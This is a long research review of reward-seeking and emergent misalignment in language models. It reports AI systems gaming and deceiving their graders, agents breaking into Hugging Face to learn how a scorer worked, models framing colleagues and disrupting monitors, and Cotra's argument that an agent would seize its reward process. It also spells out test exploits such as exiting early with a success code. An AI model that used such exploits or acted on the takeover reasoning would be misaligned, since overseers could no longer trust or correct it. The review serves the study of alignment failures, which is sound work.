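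Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts on a coding task the model couldn't complete. On the log task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't know whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning. On a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

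### The grader against the user

A model can think about reward constantly without acting on it, so the more useful experiments put reward in conflict with what someone has asked for. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a companion to the work on metagaming, does this with a simple task in which the model has to output a number. The instructions call for one kind of number, while a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn more reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3.

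The experimenters varied the setup to see whether the model was merely confused. It increasingly followed the hint when the field was named something like "score" or "grade", but not when the name suggested something bad, such as "cost". When they wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning and followed it. It still sometimes followed the hint after they told it that doing so would be misaligned, and even when they said a human would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. When it disregarded that threat, it had often convinced itself that the threat was a bluff.

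This looks like a model that cares about reward more than about the user, but a strange hint about grading in a prompt is strong evidence of a test, and a model might follow the hint because it thinks the experimenter wants to see whether it can. The promise-breaking results avoid this problem because the invented documents behind them change the model's beliefs through training instead of through the prompt. Højmark and colleagues also used such documents to compare checkpoints of o3 during its training.

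Højmark and colleagues used coding-style preferences that have nothing to do with safety for the comparison. One copy of a checkpoint learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. A model that ignores what it has read about both sides has a gap of zero, and a model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 points. The gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the researchers set users against leaders instead, or either against an invented European law, the corresponding gap stayed near zero. So the model didn't simply become more obedient to whatever authority its documents described.

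They checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to game their graders. One, based on the openly available gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The other changed much less, which matched Redwood's own impression of how thoroughly it had learned to cheat. The 33-point gap means the unmodified model already leaned towards its graders, though nobody had deliberately trained it to game them.

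This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking without anyone intending it. However, the study of metagaming, the number experiment and the comparison of checkpoints all rely on o3's training, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming also rose in more recent runs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This awareness is weaker evidence than the grader gap because a model can know about a grader and ignore it.

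### Four readings of "to get higher reward"

According to Turner, a model that writes this may be using "reward" loosely, repeating the way AIs talk in the text it has read, or wanting reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Loose usage could explain much of o3's written reasoning, which uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. But it doesn't explain the grader gap. A model that only wanted to do well by the user would have followed the user's preference, and these models often followed the grader's instead. In the number experiment, o3's late checkpoint also sometimes disobeyed an explicit instruction.

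It is harder to rule out that models are repeating what they read about reward-hungry AIs. They had read it before reinforcement learning started, and the habit still became stronger during it, so reinforcement learning contributed something. But it may only have led them to play a familiar role more often. Turner's second forecast is meant to separate these possibilities, which none of these experiments does. This may not matter much for the relocated argument, because a model that consistently plays a reward-seeker will act like one.

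The experimenters disagree with others about whether o3 wanted reward for its own sake. A common reaction was that the late checkpoint just wanted reward on the episode, which would be less worrying. The researcher who ran the number experiment replied that "we can't tell what it is", because almost any question about the model's motives makes it reason at length about what the experimenters really want. A commenter objected that a schemer would not reveal itself by following such an obvious hint. The researcher answered that the checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so it had no reason to expect openness to hurt it, and that developers rarely do expensive retraining over such a minor offence. The commenter's objection has some force, since a careful schemer would gain almost nothing from the hint. But it applies only to a schemer that plans coherently, and the researcher doubts that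 a model of o3's ability could pursue a hidden long-term goal that well.

### Tampering, Hugging Face and the forecasts

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Claude edited its own reward function 8 times, so tampering was rare in that experiment. But Carson Denison and colleagues had trained the model on only a handful of environments it could game before giving it the chance to tamper, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear about politics. If *Physics of RL* is right about the diversity of training environments, the experiment is a weak test of what happens when developers train on thousands of them.

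A more recent case is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

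Caring this much about a scorer looks like reward-seeking. When the agents discussed altering their own records, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about deceiving the scorer, never people, which doesn't fit an agent that mainly wants to look good to humans. But some agents knowingly ruined their chances on their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent that wanted only its own score would not do. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they did this. They didn't investigate how training produced any of this behaviour.

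The incident comes closest to meeting Turner's requirement that the system try to influence the reward signal, since deceiving whatever assigns the reward counts. It fails the other requirements, or at least nobody can say that it meets them. Agents given impossible tasks could not choose to complete the task and forgo the reward, so they never faced the choice in the forecast. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model involved. The o3 experiments did put reward in conflict with instructions, but following a hint or writing a list comprehension doesn't interfere with the reward signal. None of these results resolves the first forecast, and the second can't resolve yes unless the first does.

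Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a test closer to Turner's choice. Developers offer the AI either a guaranteed payment for cooperating, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well, or a 99% chance of whatever easily provided outcome it most wants, such as a high reward, without doing the task. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, to estimate roughly how much it wants reward apart from the work. The paper reports two trials with Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having such preferences. In one, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 if it completed the task. In the other, it rejected both options. Two trials can't establish much, especially since the model had seen a draft explaining what the test was for.

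Turner's forecasts could stay unresolved even if reward-seeking became common. The relocated argument's fourth step, in which the system acts against what it knows people want, doesn't need an agent that edits its reward function. An agent that keeps a promise when it thinks graders value honesty, and breaks it when it thinks they value finishing the task, is enough to support that step wherever graders err. There is reasonable evidence that one developer's training produced such an agent, though safety training later changed it. None of these experiments gave the agent a chance to take control of the people who supply its reward, so they don't show whether it would have wanted reward badly enough to do so.

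## Whether gaming learned on flawed tasks spreads to other behaviour

The relocated argument holds only if whatever training reinforces on faulty tests carries over to other situations. Our coding agent might exploit weaknesses it never encountered in training. It might also misbehave in ways that earn no score, such as blaming a colleague for its own mistake.

Researchers find that gaming learned on flawed tasks spreads to new exploits fairly reliably, but whether it spreads to wider misconduct depends heavily on the model and the training setup.

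### New tests, new exploits

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies small, openly available models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and tracks their true performance alongside the reward. In two models, cheating began once true performance had stopped improving, and in two others true performance fell as cheating began. The models then also cheated on two standard sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set, where cheating is more difficult.

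*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, helps to separate knowing how to cheat from being inclined to. The group built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest only require a particular string in a comment. In a hard one, the checker works out the expected answer from the same inputs it gives the submitted code, so the code can tamper with them. The group fine-tuned (further trained) models on some of the exploits and tested them on the rest. Qwen models got better at unfamiliar exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, but GPT-OSS models got better whether or not they were asked. The Qwen models seem to have learned how to hack, while the GPT-OSS models seem to have also gained some inclination to do it.

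Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread without using reward. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), they collected conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games whatever is evaluating it. They then trained models to imitate the assistant's answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The models went on to game tasks they hadn't seen, and some also misbehaved in ways unrelated to gaming. Because the examples showed the models how to cheat, the experiment didn't test whether models would discover cheating through reinforcement learning.

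### Misconduct unrelated to the tests

People expected the wider misconduct because of an experiment that did not involve a faulty grader. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

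In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which looked for the same effect after reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding environments. The models first learned about certain exploits from either the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) or invented documents. One exploit ends the program with a success code before any test runs. Another defines an object that registers as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Models that learned to use the exploits also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

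MacDiarmid's team then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model had to carry out a task with tools. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would therefore have thought the problem was solved.

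Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the closest version they could. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems with three exploits left open, including the two above. A passing test run earned four times as much reward as correctly formatted reasoning.

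In one setup, the system prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them with most of the settings the team tried. In the other setup, the models were trained on roughly 70,000 invented documents about the exploits before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention the exploits. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this setup, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

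The team then ran Anthropic's six tests of misconduct, in a version corrected for some false positives. For the first setup, the table shows the most misaligned run of each model except GPT-OSS 120B, which changed very little. For the second setup, it shows every run that learned to cheat.

| Model | Source of the exploits | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
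| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first document run, a single test, framing a colleague, accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points of misconduct. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions, the ones that had drawn pro-Nazi answers.

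Some of the misconduct also seems unrelated to cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models the same way, but with the exploits closed, and the Olmo 7B comparison also drifted towards misalignment, which makes the 12.8% harder to interpret. Training on the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid's team had not seen. When Golechha's team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat and became significantly *less* misaligned.

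So the effect is real in at least some models, but it is weaker and less consistent outside Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues wonder whether larger models would show more of it, and whether the exploits in their experiments were too easy to memorise. One result fits the second idea. In some runs they penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. It still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. These runs produced less misconduct than runs in which the model reasoned openly about cheating. The team suspects that a model that cheats without reasoning about it has only memorised the exploit.

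### Honest answers can teach cheating too

If the reasoning behind an action matters as well as the action, even a perfect grader of answers could reinforce the wrong reasoning. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to show this with a small experiment.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems like our median exercise, each with one incorrect test. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem and discarded the cheating ones, using a language-model judge and checks by hand, which left 146 honest answers. Then they trained the model on these answers with the cheating prompt removed.

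On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before training. When trained on honest answers with the original prompt left in place, it cheated less.

The difference must come from something in the honest answers other than the code. The model wrote them under instructions to pass the tests at any cost. It mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the incorrect expectations and then wrote the correct function. Training on these answers without the prompt taught the model to think about tests unprompted, and a model that thinks about tests more will sometimes game them.

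Models can pick up traits from text written by a copy of themselves, through patterns that mean nothing to a reader, and this might explain the result. The team therefore trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but still more than versions trained with the prompt left in. Something readable in the text must therefore contribute to the effect. Several readers asked what would happen if the team trained on the code without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test, and without it the explanation remains a good guess.

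The team says this is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, and it trained the model to imitate selected answers, without reinforcement learning. Still, the result complicates the argument that blames grader errors, because gaming increased even though there were no errors in judging the answers during selection.

Turner counts the experiment as a success for the view he set out in 2022, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A critic in the comments replied that the idea was hardly new, because stories about scheming had always been about systems that get high reward for the wrong reasons. Another reader distinguished between strengthening a line of reasoning and strengthening a computation inside the network. Training clearly favours the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer, since that reasoning is part of the text it strengthens. It is less certain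 that training favours the computation that produced the text, because an update pushes towards whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that may strengthen a different computation. This experiment tests only the claim about reasoning, but Turner's trash robot example depends on the claim about computation.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If developers can't find and fix the faulty test in the median exercise, they could instead tell the agent during training to make the tests pass even if the program is wrong in general. The agent would add the same extra line and still score 1, but it would now be doing what the user asked. After training, the developers would go back to the normal instructions.

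Two groups tested this idea at about the same time, and both called it *inoculation prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model entirely on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, then checked its code against that test and two hidden ones. The model learned to cheat without the changed instructions and cheated less with them. With two of the four wordings, it wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the effect doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

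In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the wider misconduct. They took several sets of training data that make models broadly misaligned, including the *School of Reward Hacks* examples, and put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each example. When tested without that sentence, GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed far less misalignment but kept the narrow habit that the data taught. A model can therefore learn to game its evaluations without the gaming spreading to other misconduct.

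Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The earlier example, in which the parameter z sets the probability p that our agent exploits a faulty test, shows how this could work. If training raises p from 0.01 to 0.99, z has to rise by 9.2. Now suppose a second, otherwise identical agent is given permission to cheat, which adds enough to z for p to start at 0.9. Training then has to raise z by only 2.4 for p to reach 0.99. Both agents end up exploiting 99% of faulty tests and collecting the same reward. Without the permission, though, the second agent exploits only 10%, while the first still exploits 99%.

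The same arithmetic suggests that the protection weakens with more training. If training continues until the second agent exploits 99.9% of faulty tests, its rate without permission rises to about 53%. Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two of their settings that inoculation works less well over longer training. They also found, as this account predicts, that prompts which bring out more of the bad behaviour before training tend to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tried. The fifth case doesn't fit this account, because the small Qwen model ignored the instructions to cheat before training, yet they still worked as inoculation.

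The method is also unreliable. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct worked much less well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out misconduct often fail to do so, perhaps because the untrained model refuses.

Both groups trained their models by imitation, so their results don't show what happens when a model learns from reward. MacDiarmid's team tried the method during reinforcement learning, and it reduced wider misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

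If these results hold, a record of every action and every reward in training doesn't determine what the system has learned to pursue. Two agents can write the same programs and earn the same scores, but only one of them may go on to frame colleagues. The earlier comparison of motives reached this point by argument, and inoculation lets researchers vary what the system learns from the same behaviour. Wider misconduct can also follow gaming without any evidence that the system wants reward, since Taylor's models never received any. Nor does rewarding gaming make misconduct inevitable.

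Two attempts to reproduce the protection were less encouraging. In the UK experiments, average misalignment was highest under the prompt that invited models to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. A reader pointed this out, and Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to inoculate a model with training documents instead of instructions. It trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting tests as respectable, then ran reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

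### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that apparent success may only hide the misconduct, which is a more serious problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model's answers to ordinary questions showed no sign of misalignment. But when the team changed the question about being bored on a road trip to ask about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

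Inoculation can leave a trigger of the same kind. After training on questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, GPT-4.1 said in 31% of answers that its name was Hitler. When the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added to the training examples, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. When the prompt was restored, they claimed it almost every time, and many did so even when the prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied a lot between training runs, and another wording of the inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger.

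These experiments trained models by imitation on strange data, and the team tried to find out why Anthropic's results look better. One reason may be that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own outputs. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, the prompt later brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training on written reasoning along with the answers also cut the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Test-gaming may also be easier to inoculate against than a Nazi persona, because it is less strongly associated with evil. The team didn't run reinforcement learning, so these explanations are only suggestive.

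If our coding agent shows no misbehaviour on general questions, we still learn rather little about how it behaves in a folder of code with a failing test.

### A motive or a character

A learned motive doesn't readily explain why exploiting a test would lead a model to frame a colleague, since framing colleagues earned no reward in training. The more popular explanation is about the kind of character the model learns to play.

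A language model learns from its training text to imitate many sorts of speaker, including villains and misbehaving AIs. Later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) explains that, on this view, training the assistant to slip security holes into people's code gives the model evidence that the assistant is malicious or sarcastic. The model then behaves like that character everywhere. Exploiting tests would be weaker evidence of the same kind, and permission to exploit them would cancel it. MacDiarmid's team similarly thinks inoculation breaks an association between cheating and misalignment that the model learned from text.

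The best evidence comes from looking inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, a "toxic persona" feature, that was active in every emergently misaligned model it examined. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Some misaligned models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment in up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal.

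A result from Tan and colleagues is hard to explain any other way. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. The data contained no cheating or scoring, so there was no cheating motive to learn. They guess that the model nevertheless perceived ill intent, and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt reduced the misalignment here too.

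The character explanation has some trouble accounting for where the characters come from. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents that ought to contain such characters did not reliably produce misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Perhaps the model has to see the assistant itself behave badly, and reading about someone else doing so isn't enough. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* may have failed for a similar reason.

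*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. On this account, networks pack many concepts into overlapping directions, so an update that strengthens one bad behaviour also strengthens related ones. A model frames a colleague because its internal patterns for cheating and for framing people lie close together, not because it has adopted a character. The same paper points out that one of the persona studies relies only on correlation, which overlapping directions would also produce. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that training shifts the model towards darker characters, but adds that it also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, the misbehaving model has become less coherent as well as nastier, and we shouldn't expect it to carry out a villain's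 plans consistently.

Inoculation can't decide between a character and a learned motive, since both accounts predict that permission will help. If the user has asked for the extra line, the agent that adds it needn't be a villain, and it needn't want reward either. Other experiments would separate them better:

- Put the model in situations where misconduct fits the villain but earns nothing. A reward-seeker has no reason to praise Nazis.
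- Train copies of it on opposite beliefs about what graders reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour to match, but a villain has no special reason to.
- Suppress the toxic persona feature in a model that learned to game tests through reinforcement learning. If the misconduct stops and the model still exploits unfamiliar tests, the character accounts for the misconduct and something else drives the gaming.
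- Repeat the training on a model that has read nothing about misbehaving AIs, which is also a condition that Turner's second forecast allows.

Only the first two have been partly done, and on different models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model taking on a misaligned persona in the o3 training run in which reasoning about reward became more common. They also ran some of the questions Betley's and MacDiarmid's teams had used and found no misaligned answers. Betley's models praised Nazis without having had a reward to pursue. So an interest in graders and a misaligned persona can occur separately, and a developer who tests for one could easily miss the other.

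## Whether the case for catastrophe works without reward-seeking

A coding agent that games its tests is a nuisance, and one that also frames a colleague is worse, but its developers can retrain it or switch it off. The relocated argument ends in catastrophe, which usually means that people permanently lose control of their future and perhaps die. Anyone who wants to reach that ending from the selection claim has to add several things about the disposition that faulty graders have reinforced:

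- It persists through later training, including training that aims to remove it.
- It extends to new situations with high stakes, such as running a company's servers.
- The system acts on it competently over months or years.
- Gaining control over people and resources would serve it.
- People don't notice it, or can't correct it, in time.

The experiments on how gaming spreads are some evidence that such dispositions persist and carry over to new situations, although the stakes in them were low or invented. They provide very little evidence about long projects, control or failures of correction.

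*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) starts from flawed rewards and adds that policies will come to understand their own situation and learn to plan towards goals with a broad scope. If those goals are wrong, they could lead a system to seek power once people are using it.

### How much reward-seeking supplies

Suppose our coding agent wants reward, and a company has put it in charge of the six-month rebuild of its software. Further training probably won't remove the motive, because it may change only what the agent believes graders reward. The motive applies wherever the agent expects a score, even on unfamiliar jobs. The agent can also use any planning ability it has for rebuilding software to get a high score some other way. Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and gives an agent a direct reason to perform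 well in training.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra explains why such an agent would want control. Developers can't give it the maximum reward every time, because training only works if better results earn more. An agent that controlled its own reward could always give itself the maximum. Suppose that ordinary work earns 0.8 on average, a successful seizure of the reward process earns 1, and a failed attempt earns 0. The agent does better on average by attempting a seizure when its chance of success is above 80%. Cotra expects that chance to keep rising as AI systems become more capable relative to the people supervising them.

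She doesn't think it matters much how the agent understands reward. An agent that cares about the number in a data centre can seize the data centre and edit the number. One that cares whether people believe it is doing well can show them invented records. Either agent has good reason to look harmless until it can do these things safely, which makes it harder to correct.

So a single assumption about motive explains most of the list. It explains long-term plans and avoiding correction least well. Carlsmith expects a system that wants reward on the episode to try to seize the reward process if this brings more reward on that episode, so a short episode gives it little opportunity to do so. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, gives two more reasons to think such systems are easier to handle than schemers. Many would settle for something developers could easily provide, and they can't wait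 years for a good moment to misbehave, so developers will probably catch some of them early.

Mallen still expects them to take over if they become capable enough, because force may eventually be the most reliable way to guarantee even an easily provided outcome. In the example, developers could promise the agent a reward of 0.99 for cooperating once they no longer needed the reward to teach it anything. That would raise the chance of success the agent needs before trying to take over to 99%, which protects people until it is almost certain of winning.

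### Cotra's case for other motives

Cotra did not want her conclusion to depend on reward-seeking. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Magma then runs hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, or more, to automate research. The copies change the world so quickly that people can no longer judge their individual decisions, and the copies' rewards come to depend on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

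She assumes, for simplicity, that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce models that can do frontier science, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She says she adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions to see what would follow, not because she believes them.

In her essay, Cotra argues that Alex would try to seize control even if it isn't "motivated" to maximize reward. She finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated, alien set of desires, much as evolution left people wanting money and prestige. She argues that whatever Alex wants, it will probably get more of it if people don't have absolute control over Alex and can't use rewards to change what it wants.

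In this version, Cotra uses grader errors to argue that Alex is unlikely to end up simply wanting to help, not to explain why it would want control. If Alex did want to help and was always straightforwardly honest, it would lose reward whenever the truth displeased a mistaken evaluator, as it would have if the Catholic Church of the 1400s had trained it and asked about the solar system. Updates would push it away from its benevolent goal, or at least from acting on it. If the goal survived, Alex must have chosen to behave exactly as if it were maximizing reward. Many other goals would have produced the same behaviour, so Cotra thinks it strange to expect the benevolent one by default. She grants that a drive to help is more likely than a wish for paperclips, because helping earned reward early in training, but so did curiosity and a liking for speed.

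This seems to rule out too much. Strategy G, which faulty tests favour, still does the user's task on the 95% of exercises whose tests are sound. The grader's mistakes don't push the agent away from being helpful on those exercises. A system that helps people except where its graders err could do real harm, and may hide problems and flatter people, but it has no obvious reason to want to overthrow them.

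A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly argued that "be honest and friendly" breaks down into many smaller aims, such as being polite, not hurting anyone, and warning people that a plan will go wrong in three days. The commenter expected Alex to learn the wrong version of some of these and the right version of others. Cotra agreed that as long as people have a lot of control, no update directly rewards anything like killing them. Her story requires Alex to work out for itself, in a new situation, that it would now benefit from seizing control. She expects future systems to be able to reason this way, and thinks training pushes them to do so in pursuit of reward or something downstream of it.

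Cotra also considers whether Alex might have moral scruples, as most people do. She replies that people wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel against a group that had near-absolute control over them and didn't share their values. That is fair if Alex's values are very different from ours, but whether they would be is in dispute.

Cotra's remark about the wide variety of possible goals resembles the counting arguments that Belrose and Pope attack. Turner also attacked them in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), though he did not claim to have shown that making AI safe would be easy. Cotra doesn't rely purely on counting, since she also thinks it would be brittle to bet on training's built-in bias toward some goals over others. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that gaining control would help Alex achieve the goals it ends up with.

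### Edited rewards and what lies downstream

The same commenter doubted that Alex would want a takeover, because it would conflict with everything Alex had learned about keeping people happy. Cotra answered that developers may change rewards later. Suppose our coding agent special-cases a test and scores 1, and someone notices a month later. The natural response is to change the recorded 1 to a low number and run the update again. If developers do this routinely, training favours agents that pursue the final recorded reward, however late the last change comes.

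If someone else may check an agent's work more carefully during training, the agent has less reason to fool the person in front of it. But Cotra thinks the same training favours an agent that would accept low reward for a while, take control of the data centre, and then raise its own scores.

The commenter objected that this brings reward-seeking back into a section that, according to its heading, does without it, and that an agent that cared about not hurting people would not find an edited record attractive. Cotra replied that Alex doesn't need to value reward for its own sake, as long as it cares about something causally downstream of reward, such as "more copies of myself", or has a long-term goal that requires it to be around to work towards it. A footnote in Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay gives the example of an AI that wants to discover all the secrets of the universe. It will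 want a high final reward because that makes it more likely that the future contains models like it.

The commenter accepted that edited rewards could teach a model to care about the longer term, but saw no reason why it wouldn't care about a long-term version of making people smile.

Cotra is right that reward-seeking in the strict sense isn't necessary. But her replacement amounts to influence-seeking or scheming, which is closely related. The selection claim also covers many dispositions that are neither, including those of Turner's trash robot and of a bundle of habits. Cotra needs a goal that extends beyond the episode and that control would help achieve, and she doesn't show that selection by fallible graders tends to produce one.

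She takes Alex's competence as a premise, and her assumption about basic precautions accounts for most of the difficulty of correcting it. She is open about both. In the appendices she says she would change her mind mainly if someone pointed out flaws in the argument, and she mentions stronger arguments that Alex would "generalize habits" rather than goals.

### Learning to avoid getting caught

Cotra thinks that punishing early warning signs would make Alex more patient, because an agent that has lost reward for a clumsy attempt at control learns not to make attempts that people can detect. Steven Byrnes (2025) bases his argument in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* on this point, but he doesn't start with an agent that wants reward.

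Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. Software tests, human ratings and reward models are all behaviorist, and so is almost every reward function in the research literature. With such a function, punishing lying is the same as punishing getting caught lying. Graders will sometimes miss a violation, so they reinforce "follow the rules" inconsistently, while they reinforce "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time. Byrnes expects the second rule to win. He doesn't think its complexity will protect us, since existing game-playing systems can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

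The coding agent shows how this would work. Suppose a monitor catches half of its exploits. Alongside H and G, consider a careful strategy that exploits a faulty test only when the monitor will miss it. The average rewards on exercises with faulty tests are:

| Strategy | Caught exploits score −1 | Caught exploits score −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always does the user's task (H) | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits every faulty test (G) | 0 | −1.5 |
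| Exploits only when the monitor will miss it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A harsher penalty defeats reckless gaming but doesn't affect careful gaming. A better monitor slows the spread of careful gaming. If the monitor catches 99% of exploits, the careful strategy averages only 0.01 on these exercises and needs 50 times as much training to spread as it does against a monitor that catches half.

Real agents can't be sure what a monitor will miss, so the penalty again has some deterrent effect. The earlier limit on the share of exploits a monitor can catch before gaming stops being worthwhile now applies to the exploits the agent judges safe. With a penalty of −4, the agent has to be right about more than 80% of them for gaming to be worthwhile, and with a penalty of −99, more than 99%.

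Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general version of this point in reply to Byrnes. He argued that AI assistants that watch over training only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is a much lower bar than perfection, though still a high one. Byrnes agreed that such assistants might keep an agent from going too far towards large-scale deception, but maintained the narrower claim that the agent would still love to escape control if it were confident of getting away with it. He compared the agent to a small child who likes climbing things and sincerely wants to climb the biggest mountain in the world. It's easy to keep the child from climbing Everest but very hard to get rid of the desire to climb it.

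Developers could also give the agent fake chances to misbehave and punish it for taking them, but Byrnes thinks this would teach it to recognise traps. A prisoner who has been caught escaping a few times still wants to leave, and he will if a riot kills the guards and a bus is waiting outside.

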